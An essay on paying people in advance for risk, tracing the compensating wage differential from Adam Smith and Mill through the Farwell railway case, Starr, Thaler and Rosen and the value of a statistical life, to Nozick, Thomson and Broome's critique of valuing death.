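# Paying people in advance for risk, and the critique of the compensating wage differential

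## What it means to pay people for a risk in advance

An employer may offer a worker more money for a dangerous job than a safe job would pay. Suppose a roofing firm pays $22 an hour for work in its yard and $25 for similar work on steep roofs, where a fall can kill. Economists call the additional $3 a compensating wage differential, or risk premium, which is the extra pay a job carries because it is dangerous or unpleasant, other things being equal. Defenders of the arrangement argue that the $3 is not only an inducement but also payment for the danger, made before any accident happens, so the firm may send a worker onto the roof without wronging her, even if she later gets hurt.

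People make the same argument outside employment, for instance when a company that wants to open a waste dump pays the households nearby. The claim is moral, though its defenders often use economics to support it. Much depends on what counts as paying someone for a risk.

### Imposing a risk, and when the money comes

Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for an act or policy that exposes other people to a chance of harm. The term sounds more hostile than it should, because hardly anyone sets out to raise a stranger's chance of injury. Hayenhjelm points out in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* that people who impose risks are usually pursuing some good that has danger as a side effect.

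It can also be unclear who has imposed a risk on whom. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta describe a hang-glider pilot who plans to land in a field. The danger to others is negligible if the field is empty but serious if someone is walking there. One can ask how much danger gliding adds where people already walk, or how much walking adds where people already land. The same problem arises with a roof, which endangers no roofer until the firm offers the job and someone takes it. On the broad definition, the firm still imposes a risk, and whether the roofer agreed to it is a separate question.

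Ex ante compensation goes to everyone exposed to a risk. They receive it before anyone knows who will be harmed, and they keep it whatever happens. Ex post compensation is paid after the harm, and only to those who suffered it. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, use payments to all the residents around a toxic waste site as an example of ex ante compensation, and workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work, as an example of ex post compensation. The roofer's $3 is ex ante compensation because it comes with every pay packet, and a roofer who retires uninjured doesn't have to return any of it.

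A payment is ex ante if it is made before anyone knows the outcome, even if the exposure has already happened. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally irradiate during an experiment. Her chance of an incurable cancer goes up slightly, and for some time nobody will be able to tell whether she has it. If the scientists pay her at once, they pay ex ante, although she has already been irradiated. The case also shows why someone might prefer to pay early. If the scientists wait and Jones develops the cancer, probably no sum will make up for her death, but she might well have accepted a moderate sum for the small chance of it.

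Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave the definition of full compensation that most later writers use. A payment fully compensates a person for an act if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been had nobody done the act. When she is paid in advance, we have to choose whether to judge this by her prospects or by what actually happens, because a payment can leave her prospects no worse and still leave her much worse off if the harm occurs.

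### One victim in a thousand

If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200,000, each person's expected loss is $200, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. If exactly one of them will lose the money, it would cost the operator of the risky activity $200,000 either to pay everyone $200 now or to wait and compensate the victim in full.

Paying 1,000 people $200 each in advance costs the same as fully compensating the one person who suffers a $200,000 loss. But advance payment leaves 999 people $200 richer than if the activity had never taken place, and the victim $199,800 poorer. If the victim gets the whole sum afterwards, all 1,000 finish where they started.

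Judged before the loss struck, the victim in the advance scheme was arguably fully compensated. McCarthy (1997) gives a smaller example in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, in which a risk-neutral person who receives $10 for bearing a one in ten chance of losing $100 has prospects as good as if she had neither the risk nor the money. By that measure, each of the 1,000 people received exactly what the risk was worth, but measured after the event, the victim received a thousandth of what she lost. An advance payment can therefore be full compensation for a risk but almost no compensation for the harm, and defenders of hazard pay who call it "full" need to say which they mean.

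McCarthy observes that a guarantee to repay whoever suffers the harm also fully compensates everyone for bearing the risk, because each person either loses nothing or gets the loss back. This holds even if nobody knows the odds, whereas someone who pays in advance has to know them to pay the right amount. If the true chance were 1 in 500, each expected loss would be $400 and the $200 would cover half of it.

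The $200 figure also assumes that people do not mind risk itself, but most people do. Suppose someone's entire wealth is $250,000 and, as economists commonly assume, a given percentage change in it always matters equally to her. She would need about $400, twice her expected loss, for her prospects to be as good as before. Fear can raise the figure further. McCarthy notes that someone who knows of a risk and dreads it seems to need more than someone who bears the same risk unknowingly.

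Real hazards rarely have a fixed number of victims either. If the 1,000 chances are independent, there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody suffers the loss, a 37 per cent chance that one person does, and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Paying in advance always costs $200,000, while paying afterwards costs that much on average but might cost nothing or $600,000 in a given year. A firm could reasonably like the certainty of the advance scheme, but under it the people exposed to the hazard bear the uncertainty instead.

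People paid in advance for a risk could pool the money. If all 1,000 put their $200 into a common fund and exactly one of them lost, the fund would repay the victim in full. Advance payment with universal insurance is therefore equivalent to compensation after the loss, and a defender of hazard pay might say that a worker who spends the extra pay on something else has made her own choice. That is a fair point, but insurers charge for their own costs, so $200 would not quite buy the cover, and many people don't buy it anyway. Adler and Sanchirico say one standard reason for having workers' compensation is that workers fail to buy insurance they rationally should, given their dislike of risk. They add a reason that would remain even if workers insured sensibly. Everyone on a factory floor may have equal prospects because they face the same chance of injury, but only an unlucky few will actually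 be injured.

### Three questions about the extra pay

The defence of the roofer's wage depends on the answers to three questions, which people on both sides tend to run together:

- Do people in fact receive more money for bearing more risk?
- Is the money enough?
- Would enough money make it permissible to expose them?

In principle, evidence about wages can settle whether dangerous jobs pay more, other things being equal. The difficulty is in holding those other things equal. A roofer might earn more than a yard hand because she has scarcer skills or because her union bargains harder, and then some of the $3 is not payment for the risk of falling.

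Judging whether the extra pay is enough requires a standard to compare it with. The roofer might need at least an extra $5 an hour to be as well off, before she knows whether she will be hurt, as she would be in the yard. If she gets an extra $3, the dangerous job pays more but she is still $2 an hour short. A risk premium in the wage data therefore does not show that anyone has been fully compensated.

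Wage surveys can't show whether imposing a risk is permissible, but examples from outside the workplace can help. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines a rule that lets anyone aim a six-chambered revolver loaded with five rounds at another person's legs and pull the trigger once, provided the shooter compensates them for any injury. He says this would clearly be wrong even if the payment fully repaired the damage. In McCarthy's example, he drives in the country for pleasure every Sunday, exposing a man who lives near the road to a one in a million risk of death. McCarthy thinks this is plainly permissible, and he doesn't suggest that he must pay the man first.

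If both judgements are right, full payment is sometimes not enough to justify a risk, and advance payment is sometimes unnecessary. Neither case refutes the defence of hazard pay, because neither closely resembles that of the roofer, who took a job doing useful work that puts her in serious danger. But given these cases, a defender has to explain why money makes the difference for the roofer and not in the revolver case. The obvious explanation is that she agreed, but then her agreement may be what justifies exposing her to the danger, and the $3 may only have persuaded her to agree.

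### Payment without agreement, and agreement without payment

Being paid for a risk is separate from agreeing to it. The roofing contract includes both, which makes it easy to credit the money with what the agreement achieved. But Jones could receive a generous cheque for the radiation without ever having agreed to it, and a government could send a small annual payment to every household under a flight path, including those that object to the planes. People can also agree to a risk without being paid, as volunteer firefighters do when they accept serious danger.

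Nozick distinguishes consent from payment. "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings," he writes, at whatever price the person chooses, including none. He argues at length about the separate question of whether payment could open the border without consent. The difference also affects how much people are paid. Someone whose permission others need can refuse until they offer her part of what they stand to gain, whereas someone they may compensate without asking gets only enough to leave her no worse off.

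Hayenhjelm argues that we cannot infer someone's consent to a risk from her preferences, even when we guess those preferences accurately. If a person would be just as happy with the harm and the money as with neither, she would not mind, and it can seem that she has as good as agreed. Hayenhjelm traces this thought to everyday life, where people borrow a partner's umbrella on a wet morning because they know that the partner "would not mind". But inferring consent to a risk in this way takes away a person's right to decide when she knows enough to choose. A voter who has so far read only one candidate's policies may prefer that candidate today, but nobody may cast her vote for her on that basis.

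An employer can ask each worker about a risk, and normally does, so it has little reason to rely on an informed guess. A guess may be the best anyone can do when small risks are spread over large populations, as when drivers put strangers at risk, because nobody can ask everyone.

Even when people are asked and agree, their agreement can carry much less weight because of their circumstances. Background conditions are the circumstances, such as real alternatives and adequate income, that make someone's choice to accept a risk a free one. A roofer with two other job offers and some savings has them. A roofer who will lose her home unless she starts on Monday may sign the same contract for the same $25, but it is much less clear that she accepted the risk freely. The test of full compensation does not solve this problem. Hayenhjelm warns that if a person is poor enough, food and shelter alone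 might leave her better off overall than before, so someone could seriously harm her and still meet the "no worse off" standard.

### Sharing in the benefits

Being paid for a risk is different from sharing in the benefits of a risky activity, which people who defend such activities often say those exposed to them do. A payment for risk goes to people because they bear the risk, and a true risk premium rises and falls with the danger, whereas the benefits go to whoever is in a position to enjoy them. If the roofing firm fitted guard rails that removed the danger, there would be no reason to pay the $3, but the roofer would still benefit from dry houses, along with everyone else in town.

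Some activities benefit the people they endanger much more than others do. Ambulances that run red lights endanger everybody on the road. Endörfer cites the philosopher Aaron James's point that most people accept this because they each have a good chance of needing a fast ride to hospital one day. An ordinary resident may have better prospects with speeding ambulances than without them, in which case there is no loss to compensate. Endörfer contrasts this with Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path and never flies. Ten million people share Jeb's position, each with a one in a million lifetime chance of being hit by falling debris, so we should expect about ten of them to be injured. They get nothing from air travel in return. Endörfer argues that many real activities divide people into those who can expect to gain overall and those who can expect to lose.

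In his definition, Nozick compares how the person at risk fares with how she would fare if nobody did the act, in which case she would also lack its benefits. Any benefit she gets from the act is therefore already counted in working out whether it leaves her worse off, and by how much. If it does, a payment has to cover the remaining loss. Offering her the same benefits as payment for that loss would count them twice.

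## How wages came to be treated as payment for danger, 1776 to 1983

Economists usually trace the risk premium to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), although Smith was mainly trying to explain why pay differs between trades. In the chapter *Of Wages and Profit in the Different Employments of Labour and Stock*, Smith argues that within a neighbourhood the "whole of the advantages and disadvantages" of different jobs must be equal or always moving towards equality. People would crowd into a trade that was plainly better than the rest until its pay fell, and would leave one that was plainly worse unless employers paid more to keep them. Because competition evens out the overall advantages of jobs, wages have to differ wherever jobs differ in other respects.

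Smith's best example is coal mining. A blacksmith, who had learned a trade, seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a collier, "who is only a labourer", earned in eight. Smith's explanation was that the blacksmith's work was a little cleaner, less dangerous, and done above ground in daylight. He reported that colliers commonly earned about double a common labourer's wage at Newcastle, and about triple in many parts of Scotland. He argued that if such earnings more than made up for the unpleasantness of the job, new competitors would soon bring them down.

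The argument holds only under what Smith called "perfect liberty", the freedom to choose an occupation and to change it as often as one likes. He thought no government in Europe allowed this. Even with perfect liberty, he added, the balance holds only for jobs that have long been known in the area, are in their ordinary state, and provide a worker's main living. Workers in a declining industry, for instance, often accept less than the job would otherwise have to pay because they don't want to leave their old trade. By these conditions, we shouldn't expect workers to get a full premium for handling a new chemical that nobody understands, or for mining in a town that is losing its mines.

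Smith was much less sure that danger raised wages than that dirty work did. He observed that soldiers earned less than common labourers, despite the obvious risk, because young men enlisted in the hope of glory. Common sailors lived with constant hardship and danger for about a labourer's wage. He thought most people undervalue the chance of loss, citing as evidence that at least nineteen houses in twenty had no fire insurance even though premiums were moderate. He concluded that dangers people hope to escape through courage and skill do not raise wages in any job, but that wages in trades known to be "very unwholesome" are always remarkably high. On this view, a lead works would have to pay extra, but a roofing firm might not if its roofers trusted their balance.

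Smith also saw that a return can rise with risk and still be too small. Profits are generally higher in hazardous trades such as smuggling, but he thought they do not fully compensate for the risk, because hopeful adventurers keep joining and their competition lowers profits. He was writing about merchants' profits, but a worker who overrates her luck could accept too small a premium for the same reason.

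### Mill's reply

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill accepted that Smith's rule mostly holds between jobs of about the same grade done by similar people. But he called it "altogether a false view" of agreeable and disagreeable work in general. Exhausting and repulsive jobs, he wrote, are nearly always "paid the worst of all", because the people who do them can get nothing else.

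Mill's explanation depends on the number of people looking for work. If there were fewer labourers than jobs, nobody would do unpleasant work without extra pay, and Smith would be right. But if there are so many labourers that any offer of work is a favour, employers don't need to raise wages. Workers whom every employer wants can still choose, and the rest take what they can get. The worst jobs then go to people who are too poor or too uneducated to get any others.

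Mill added that barriers between grades of labour kept competition from correcting this. A copying clerk earned more than a bricklayer's labourer for work that he considered less than a tenth as hard and just as easy to learn. Until shortly before Mill wrote, most people had no chance to learn to read and write, so few could compete for the clerk's job. He compared the separation between grades to hereditary caste, because sons mostly entered their fathers' line of work or one of similar standing.

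Mill's observation is compatible with compensating wage differentials, which are differences in pay between jobs open to the same worker. A labourer in a filthy, dangerous job may earn more than he would in the only safer job he could get, but far less than a clerk. Comparing average pay across occupations would miss his premium. The surplus of labour is a more serious problem for Smith's theory, because when ten people are waiting for each job, the employer may not have to pay even that small premium.

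Mill agreed that compensation for hardship was "equitable". He wrote that in any just society earnings would be proportional to hardship, but that in his own they were generally in inverse proportion. Smith and Mill therefore disagreed about the facts of the labour market, and neither claimed that a higher wage settles what an employer owes an injured worker.

### The engine driver's two dollars a day

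An American court made that claim in 1842. Nicholas Farwell had been a machinist before the Boston and Worcester Rail Road hired him as an engine driver. The company paid him $2 a day, the usual rate for drivers and more than machinists earned. In October 1837 his train derailed at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel destroyed Farwell's right hand. He sued, and in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts ruled against him.

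An employer normally had to pay when its employee carelessly injured a stranger. Shaw reasoned that this rule did not cover Farwell, because his contract with the railway settled who bore which risks. The contract had no express term about accidents, so Shaw had to decide what it implied. He held that anyone who takes a job for pay accepts its ordinary dangers, and that "in legal presumption, the compensation is adjusted accordingly". He counted a fellow worker's carelessness among those dangers, and reasoned that the parties could foresee it and allow for it in the wage.

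Shaw treated an ex ante payment as a reason to refuse an ex post one, but he presumed that the ex ante payment existed. Nobody had shown how much of the gap between a driver's wage and a machinist's was for danger, and Shaw said that the railway paid its employees according to their duties and the labour and skill required. The whole difference might have been payment for Farwell's skill at driving trains. Shaw also did not ask whether the extra money was enough for the risk of losing a hand.

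Shaw also argued that his rule would make railways safer. Workers can watch one another, he wrote, report carelessness, and leave if the employer does nothing. Farwell's lawyers objected that a driver cannot supervise a switchman in a different department some distance away. Shaw replied that courts could not draw a practical line between departments, since men at neighbouring fires in a blacksmith's shop may work independently while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart work on the same rope. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain how Farwell could have protected himself. Shaw seems to have seen this difficulty, because he added that the railway's exemption did not depend only on workers' ability to look out for themselves.

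Shaw reasoned that railways owed passengers the strictest care, including care by their employees, and were "paid accordingly" through the fare. A passenger who lost a hand in the same derailment would therefore have had a much better claim than Farwell, the driver. But Shaw left open whether the company would be liable if it had supplied a defective engine or had itself been grossly negligent.

### Moving the payment to after the injury

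The rule against suing over a fellow worker's negligence was one of several obstacles for injured workers. An employer could also argue that the worker had accepted a known danger or had been careless, as the railway alleged of Farwell. Workers' compensation laws replaced this system. Britain passed one in 1897, and most American states did so between 1911 and 1920. Under these laws, the employer pays set benefits for injuries at work, usually through insurance, whoever was at fault. In return, the worker generally gives up the right to sue.

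A wage premium leaves an injured worker with little. If every driver on a line had earned an extra ten cents a day, Farwell would have received about $60 over two years. Lawsuits were a poor substitute because the worker had to prove fault, and a jury might award a great deal or nothing. Employers had their own reason to accept the change to insurance, since a regular bill is easier to plan for than an occasional large verdict.

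Shaw had himself defended strict rules for carriers and innkeepers by arguing that the law should put a risk on whoever can best guard against it. In a factory, that is often the employer, who chooses the machines and sets the pace. But benefits under these laws usually replace only part of the lost wages and pay little or nothing for pain, so dangerous jobs could still pay a premium for the losses that benefits didn't cover.

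### Starr's cube

In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, an engineer interested in nuclear power and other large technologies, tried to work out how much risk the public accepts by looking at the risks it already lives with. This method, called revealed preference, treats past behaviour as evidence of what people want. Starr concluded that the public will accept "voluntary" risks, such as those of a sport, roughly 1,000 times greater than "involuntary" ones, such as those of electric power. He also suggested that the acceptable level of risk is roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk.

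In *Workplace Pollution*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2001) describes the cube differently, writing that Starr and the economist Kip Viscusi claim that the risk of an occupation is proportional to the cube of its wages. Starr's conclusion covered more than wages. Otway and Cohen (1975), who reworked his figures in *Revealed Preferences*, quote it as a conclusion about benefits in general, "real or imagined". Wages are involved because one of Starr's two sets of evidence compared miners' accident rates with their hourly pay. The other compared the risks and benefits of activities such as driving and flying.

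Starr's curve for miners counted the entire wage as the benefit received for risk, but miners would have to be paid something even for perfectly safe work. Suppose one mine pays $3 an hour and another pays $4 and has twice the accident rate. Total pay rises by only a third while risk doubles, which makes the curve look steep. But if $2 of each wage is ordinary pay for mining, the payment for risk rises from $1 to $2, doubling along with the risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, about the average pay for basic services in American soft-coal mining in 1967, the cubic relationship became essentially a straight line. They also found that larger mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, so something other than danger was affecting pay.

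Starr's other evidence was also weak. In the best fit to his own data, risk from voluntary activities rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit instead of the third. For involuntary activities it rose with about the sixth power, but Otway and Cohen had excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no measured benefit, and that left only three points. One of the three was electric power, which Starr valued at about $1,000 per person a year. Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method would give about $100. The fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant 1,000.

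None of this undermines the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk, and Otway and Cohen agreed that people seem readier to accept risks they can control or avoid. Later writers often left out the caveats Starr had attached to his figures. The distinction mattered for workers because, as Shrader-Frechette reports, people who use this method count job risks as voluntary. Defenders of looser safety standards for workers could then say that workers had chosen the danger and that their wages paid for it.

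### Thaler and Rosen's market for risk

*The Value of Saving a Life* (Thaler and Rosen, 1976) gave Adam Smith's idea the precise model it had lacked, one that economists could test against wage data. The paper treated a job as two transactions tied together, in which the worker sells her labour to the firm and buys a certain amount of safety from it. A worker who takes a safer job at lower pay is, in effect, spending the difference on safety.

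In the model, every job has a probability of accident, *p*, and the market sets a wage for each level of *p*. Workers apply for jobs with the combination of pay and risk they like best. A firm can cut its accident rate by buying safety equipment, which lets it hire at a lower wage, so it buys equipment as long as the saving in wages exceeds the cost. Wages settle when the number of applicants at each level of risk matches the number of jobs on offer.

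Thaler and Rosen began with a case in which money can fully compensate for any injury and insurance is sold at cost. Suppose a safe job pays $40,000 a year, and a risky one carries a 1 in 50 chance of an injury that costs the worker half a year's wage. Her average loss is 1 per cent of her pay. The risky job must pay about $40,404, because full insurance costs $404 and leaves her with $40,000 whether or not she gets hurt. All workers would accept the same extra pay, however much they dislike risk, because insurance removes the uncertainty.

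In the same example, if a workers' compensation law makes the employer buy the insurance, the wage for the risky job falls back to $40,000. "Workers always pay these costs, whether or not they nominally do so," Thaler and Rosen wrote. In their model, the law redirects money that workers would have received in advance to those who get injured, without adding to what employers pay for risk. Thaler and Rosen said this holds only if the benefits match the real losses and the law doesn't make workers take more insurance than they would have bought anyway.

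Death does not fit this case, because no insurance payment can restore the worker to where she was. Thaler and Rosen dealt with such harms by letting the value of money depend on what has happened to the person. With only two possible outcomes, life and death, we can write a worker's expected utility, the average of how good each outcome is for her weighted by its probability, as

(1 − *p*)*U*(*w*) + *pV*(*w*)

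Here *p* is her chance of being killed and *w* is her wage. *U*(*w*) is how good it is for her to be alive with that wage, and *V*(*w*) is how she now rates being dead and leaving the money to her family. If the danger rises slightly, her pay has to rise by just enough to keep the total unchanged. The rate at which it must rise is

d*w*/d*p* = [*U*(*w*) − *V*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*)*U*′(*w*) + *pV*′(*w*)]

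The numerator is what she loses by dying. The denominator is the average value to her of one more dollar. That dollar is worth *U*′(*w*) to her if she lives and *V*′(*w*) as something to leave behind if she dies, and the average weights each value by its probability. Dividing the numerator by the denominator expresses her loss in dollars.

Suppose a worker would lose 10 million units of utility by dying, gains one unit from each extra dollar, and currently faces almost no risk of death. An added 1 in 10,000 chance of death lowers her expected utility by 1,000 units, so she needs $1,000 to accept it. A poorer worker would lose just as much by dying, but she needs the money more and gains two units from each extra dollar, so she would accept the same risk for $500.

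People also differ in how much they fear danger and how well they cope with it, and in the model the riskiest jobs go to those who will take them for the least extra pay. Thaler and Rosen used insurers' records of death rates in hazardous occupations, so their figures came largely from such jobs. A typical worker might have wanted considerably more, and Thaler and Rosen called their estimates "rather conservative".

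In the model, the extra pay is always enough, judged by the worker's prospects. She chooses the job she likes best, so in her own judgment she is at least as well off as she would be in the safer job she turned down. But this follows from the assumption that she knows the risk and chooses freely, and no wage data could have shown otherwise. The model also compares her job only with the others she could get, and for one of Mill's labourers the alternative might be no job at all.

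### The value of a statistical life

Economists can convert a wage premium for a small risk into a value per death, which they call the value of a statistical life. If workers get an extra $1,000 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 annual chance of being killed, that value is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. Smith and Gilbert (1985), in *The Valuation of Environmental Risks Using Hedonic Wage Models*, explain the same calculation in terms of a group. Among 10,000 workers, the added risk means one more expected death a year, and together those workers receive an extra $10 million a year.

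Each person in the group has accepted $1,000 for a small chance of death, and nobody has agreed to die for $10 million. The one who is killed has received $1,000 like everyone else. We also can't apply the same rate to large risks. At that rate, a worker would accept a 1 in 2 chance of death for $5 million, and most people would refuse. This is because, as *p* approaches 1 in the formula above, the denominator approaches *V*′(*w*), the value of a dollar to her once she is dead. If she has nobody to leave it to, that may be almost nothing, and the pay she would need grows without limit.

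The figure also leaves out what other people would pay to save a particular worker. Thaler and Rosen said they were measuring what people would pay for their own safety, and ignoring what their family and friends would pay to save them. If one of the 10,000 roofers were trapped under a collapsed roof, her rescuers would have no reason to stop once they had spent $10 million.

By the early 1980s American regulators were using wage studies to value risks outside the workplace, including the health risks of air pollution. Smith and Gilbert doubted that the figures applied to those risks. The people most at risk from polluted air are often those with heart or lung disease, who may be very different from the workers in wage surveys. A fall from a roof kills at once, while pollution may aggravate an illness for years. People can also leave a dangerous job more easily than they can leave a polluted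 city. Still, an agency deciding how much to spend on cleaner air needs some way to compare lives saved with money spent, and a doubtful figure may be better than none. An agency that uses the $10 million figure for this purpose does not claim to have paid anyone for breathing dirty air.

### Viscusi and the informed worker

In *Risk by Choice* (1983), Viscusi used the same economics to argue about how far government should control danger at work, and he defended letting workers trade some safety for higher pay. Shrader-Frechette, who rejects the argument, cites the book in her account of how the market is supposed to set acceptable levels of risk. In that account, firms with dangerous workplaces have to pay more to attract staff, which gives them a reason to make the work safer, because they can recover the cost through lower wages. She also cites the book for a standard on portable toilets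 for cowboys, a favourite joke among people who thought American safety rules too strict.

The $1,000 premium illustrates the case against uniform safety rules. If a guard rail removes the added 1 in 10,000 risk and costs $600 per worker each year, the firm will fit it without any law, since it saves $1,000 in wages. If the rail costs $2,000, the firm will not fit it, and the workers would not want it to if the cost came out of their pay. A law requiring the rail would then force them to buy safety at twice the price they put on it. Zeckhauser and Viscusi later made a similar complaint about risk policy in general in *Risk Within Reason*, warning that society was paying too much for smaller health gains than it could achieve.

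An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the same reasoning to consumers. It objects that people often treat the mere existence of a risk as evidence that government should regulate it, even though buyers make the same trade-offs as workers. Safer cars cost more, at a rate of about $4 million for each expected death prevented.

All of this depends on workers knowing the risk. Thaler and Rosen thought that people who face danger every day have a particular interest in learning about it, above all in very risky jobs. That is plausible for a roofer, who can see the drop, but much less so for someone handling a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later. Workers can also learn on the job and quit if it is more dangerous than they expected, but quitting doesn't help someone who has already had a fatal dose. Viscusi favoured giving workers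 better information about hazards, and there would be little need for that if firms already provided it. Firms rarely tell recruits their yearly chance of being killed at work.

Suppose the true risk is 1 in 2,000 and she believes it is 1 in 10,000. She accepts $1,000 when, at her own valuation, she should have asked for $5,000. The firm also has less reason to make the roof safer. A guard rail costing $3,000 per worker would be worth buying if it saved $5,000 in wages, but it saves only $1,000, so the firm leaves the roof as it is. Accurate information would correct both mistakes if she has another job to go to. It would help Mill's labourer much less, because he may know exactly how dangerous the work is and take it anyway when nobody has offered him anything else.

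## Philosophers on whether compensation makes a risk permissible, 1974 to 1997

In Thaler and Rosen's model a worker picks the job she likes best, so the model doesn't cover whether a firm may expose her to danger without asking if it pays her. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, took up that question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her, and asked why others may not cross it whenever they fully compensate her, and why they may ever cross it without her prior consent. He rejected both a general permission and a general ban, but did not find a precise rule to replace them.

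### Fear, and the price of permission

Suppose a man would pay up to $900 to store fireworks beside his neighbour's house for a month, and she would accept the risk for $100 or more. Any price in between would leave both better off. She might get $500 if he needs her consent, but if he may go ahead and pay full compensation, she gets $100 and he keeps the whole gain of $800. Nozick had no theory of the fair price and thought nobody else had an acceptable one, but he saw no reason why every exchange should take place at the price one side likes best. He called the price the two would have agreed on "market compensation" and thought the best way to discover it was to let them negotiate.

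A roofer can try to negotiate more than the minimum. But in the overcrowded labour market Mill described, her share of the gain may be about the same as if the firm had not needed her consent.

Nozick's other main argument concerns fear. People may think a man lucky if he slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 for it. But a woman whom a stranger tells that he may break her arm next month, and will pay her $2,000 if he does, will probably spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay extra for her fear. But if the law let anyone do this, many people would be afraid, and those who weren't attacked would get nothing. No single attacker would have caused their fear, so it is hard to say who owes them compensation. Nozick concluded that this is a reason to forbid acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. He didn't think people would feel the same dread about someone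 borrowing their car and paying for the trouble.

Nozick was puzzled that people would fear a stranger breaking their arm even if they expected to be fully compensated, or to receive $500 more than enough. He answered that people fear the broken arm itself, whatever they think of the injury and the money together. He admitted that this argument would not be very deep if people who grew up among random assaults could get used to them. It also doesn't cover dangers that people never notice, such as an odourless gas. But Nozick had other reasons for not allowing every injury that is compensated. Some injuries may be beyond compensation, the person who causes them may be unable to pay, and a system that lets people cross others' boundaries for money uses the victims as means.

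The argument from fear does not count against a dangerous job that someone freely accepts, because anyone who fears the job can turn it down. Nozick mentions such jobs only in passing. He writes, with his own quotation marks, that higher wages "compensate" workers whether or not the accident happens.

### Why Nozick did not forbid every risk

If people needed consent before putting others at risk, a driver couldn't leave home until he had reached an agreement with every pedestrian he might hit. Nozick pointed out that identifying the victim in advance may be impossible, or may require a survey that costs more than the act is worth. He therefore considered allowing an act without prior consent if people do not fear it, its benefits are great enough, and reaching agreement would cost more than compensating people later. But he had no mechanism for deciding which benefits were great enough.

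Nozick listed three ways to treat an act that might harm someone. Society can forbid it, allow it if the person pays those who are actually harmed, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed. He thought the third option was plausible if the exposure itself crosses a boundary, perhaps because people know about the risk and fear it. Paying everyone would also be fairer than the alternatives, but working out each person's risk and sending her the right amount would be enormously expensive.

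The legal philosopher Charles Fried had suggested a cheaper arrangement, in which people let each other impose ordinary risks. Each driver accepts some danger from other drivers in return for the freedom to drive. Nozick objected that a child killed by a car has had no comparable benefit, and that the surviving children's future chance to drive does little to make up for this.

For deaths, Nozick suggested that the law could require a payment to the victim's estate, and that people could sell the right to this payment while alive and spend the money themselves. If the estate would receive $5 million and the chance of death is 1 in 100,000, a company might pay up to $50 for the right. He recognised that this would not fully compensate anyone who died, though each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory in advance.

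Small risks are particularly awkward for a theory of natural rights. In the tradition Nozick worked in, stealing even a penny violates its owner's rights, so no loss is too small to count. That makes it hard to explain why a tiny chance of a serious injury should be too small to count, and Nozick could not find a principled place to draw the line. Thomson complained more broadly in *Some Ruminations on Rights* that readers of his book might expect a theory of rights, or at least a clear picture of why redistributive taxes violate them, and get neither.

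### What a debt shows

Thomson's essay "Rights and Compensation" (1980) bears on whether owing someone compensation shows that one has infringed that person's right. In the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg and is retold by Spafford (2025) in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, a hiker caught in a blizzard survives by breaking a window to get into an empty cabin. Nearly everyone agrees that she may do this, and many philosophers think she then owes the owner for the window.

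According to McCarthy, Thomson holds that in cases like this the owner keeps his right that others leave his property alone. The hiker may infringe that right because her life matters more than the window, but she owes the owner a debt because she infringed it. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) adopts Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which may be permissible, and violating it, which is not. Shafer-Landau sets out the rival view that rights contain exceptions. On that view, the owner never had a right to keep out someone who would otherwise freeze to death, so the debt needs another explanation.

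The debt alone doesn't prove Thomson right. An insurer owes money after a fire without having infringed anybody's rights, and so does an employer under a workers' compensation law after an accident nobody could have prevented. Her argument has to rest on debts that arise from the act itself, not from a contract or statute.

On Thomson's account, the hiker may break in because of the blizzard, not because she compensates the owner. If she had broken the same window because she wanted a glass of the owner's wine, she would have acted wrongly even if she had left twice the cost of the repair. Likewise, someone who imposes a risk and pays what they owe for it still needs a reason that justifies imposing it.

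Without that further requirement, a factory owner who paid compensation could damage his neighbours' lungs without asking them, whenever his profit exceeded the payment. Making him pay what they would have bargained for would meet the objection to the amount paid, but they would still have no chance to refuse. Peter Railton's *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, from the 1980s, discusses pollution and natural rights. McCarthy reports that Railton suspected that theories of natural rights descended from John Locke, as Nozick's is, may be unable to give any adequate account of risk.

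### Broome's sealed box

Nozick left open whether any sum could compensate for death. That question is central to Broome's attack, in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978), on how economists assess government projects that kill people. Economists asked each person who would lose from a project how little she would accept as full compensation, and each person who would gain how much she would pay at most. If the gains exceed the losses, and the gainers actually pay the losers, nobody ends up worse off. Since no one would name a price for certain death, economists added up what people would accept for a small extra risk of it, much as they do to find the value of a statistical life.

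Broome's argument against this runs as follows:

1. The cost of a project to a person is the smallest sum that would fully compensate her for it.
2. No finite sum would compensate someone for her immediate death, because money is no good to her when she is dead.
3. So a project that is certain to kill a known person has an infinite cost by this measure.
4. If a project is certain to kill someone, not knowing who it will be does not change the cost.
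5. So such a project has an infinite cost, even if everyone exposed would accept a modest sum for her share of the risk.

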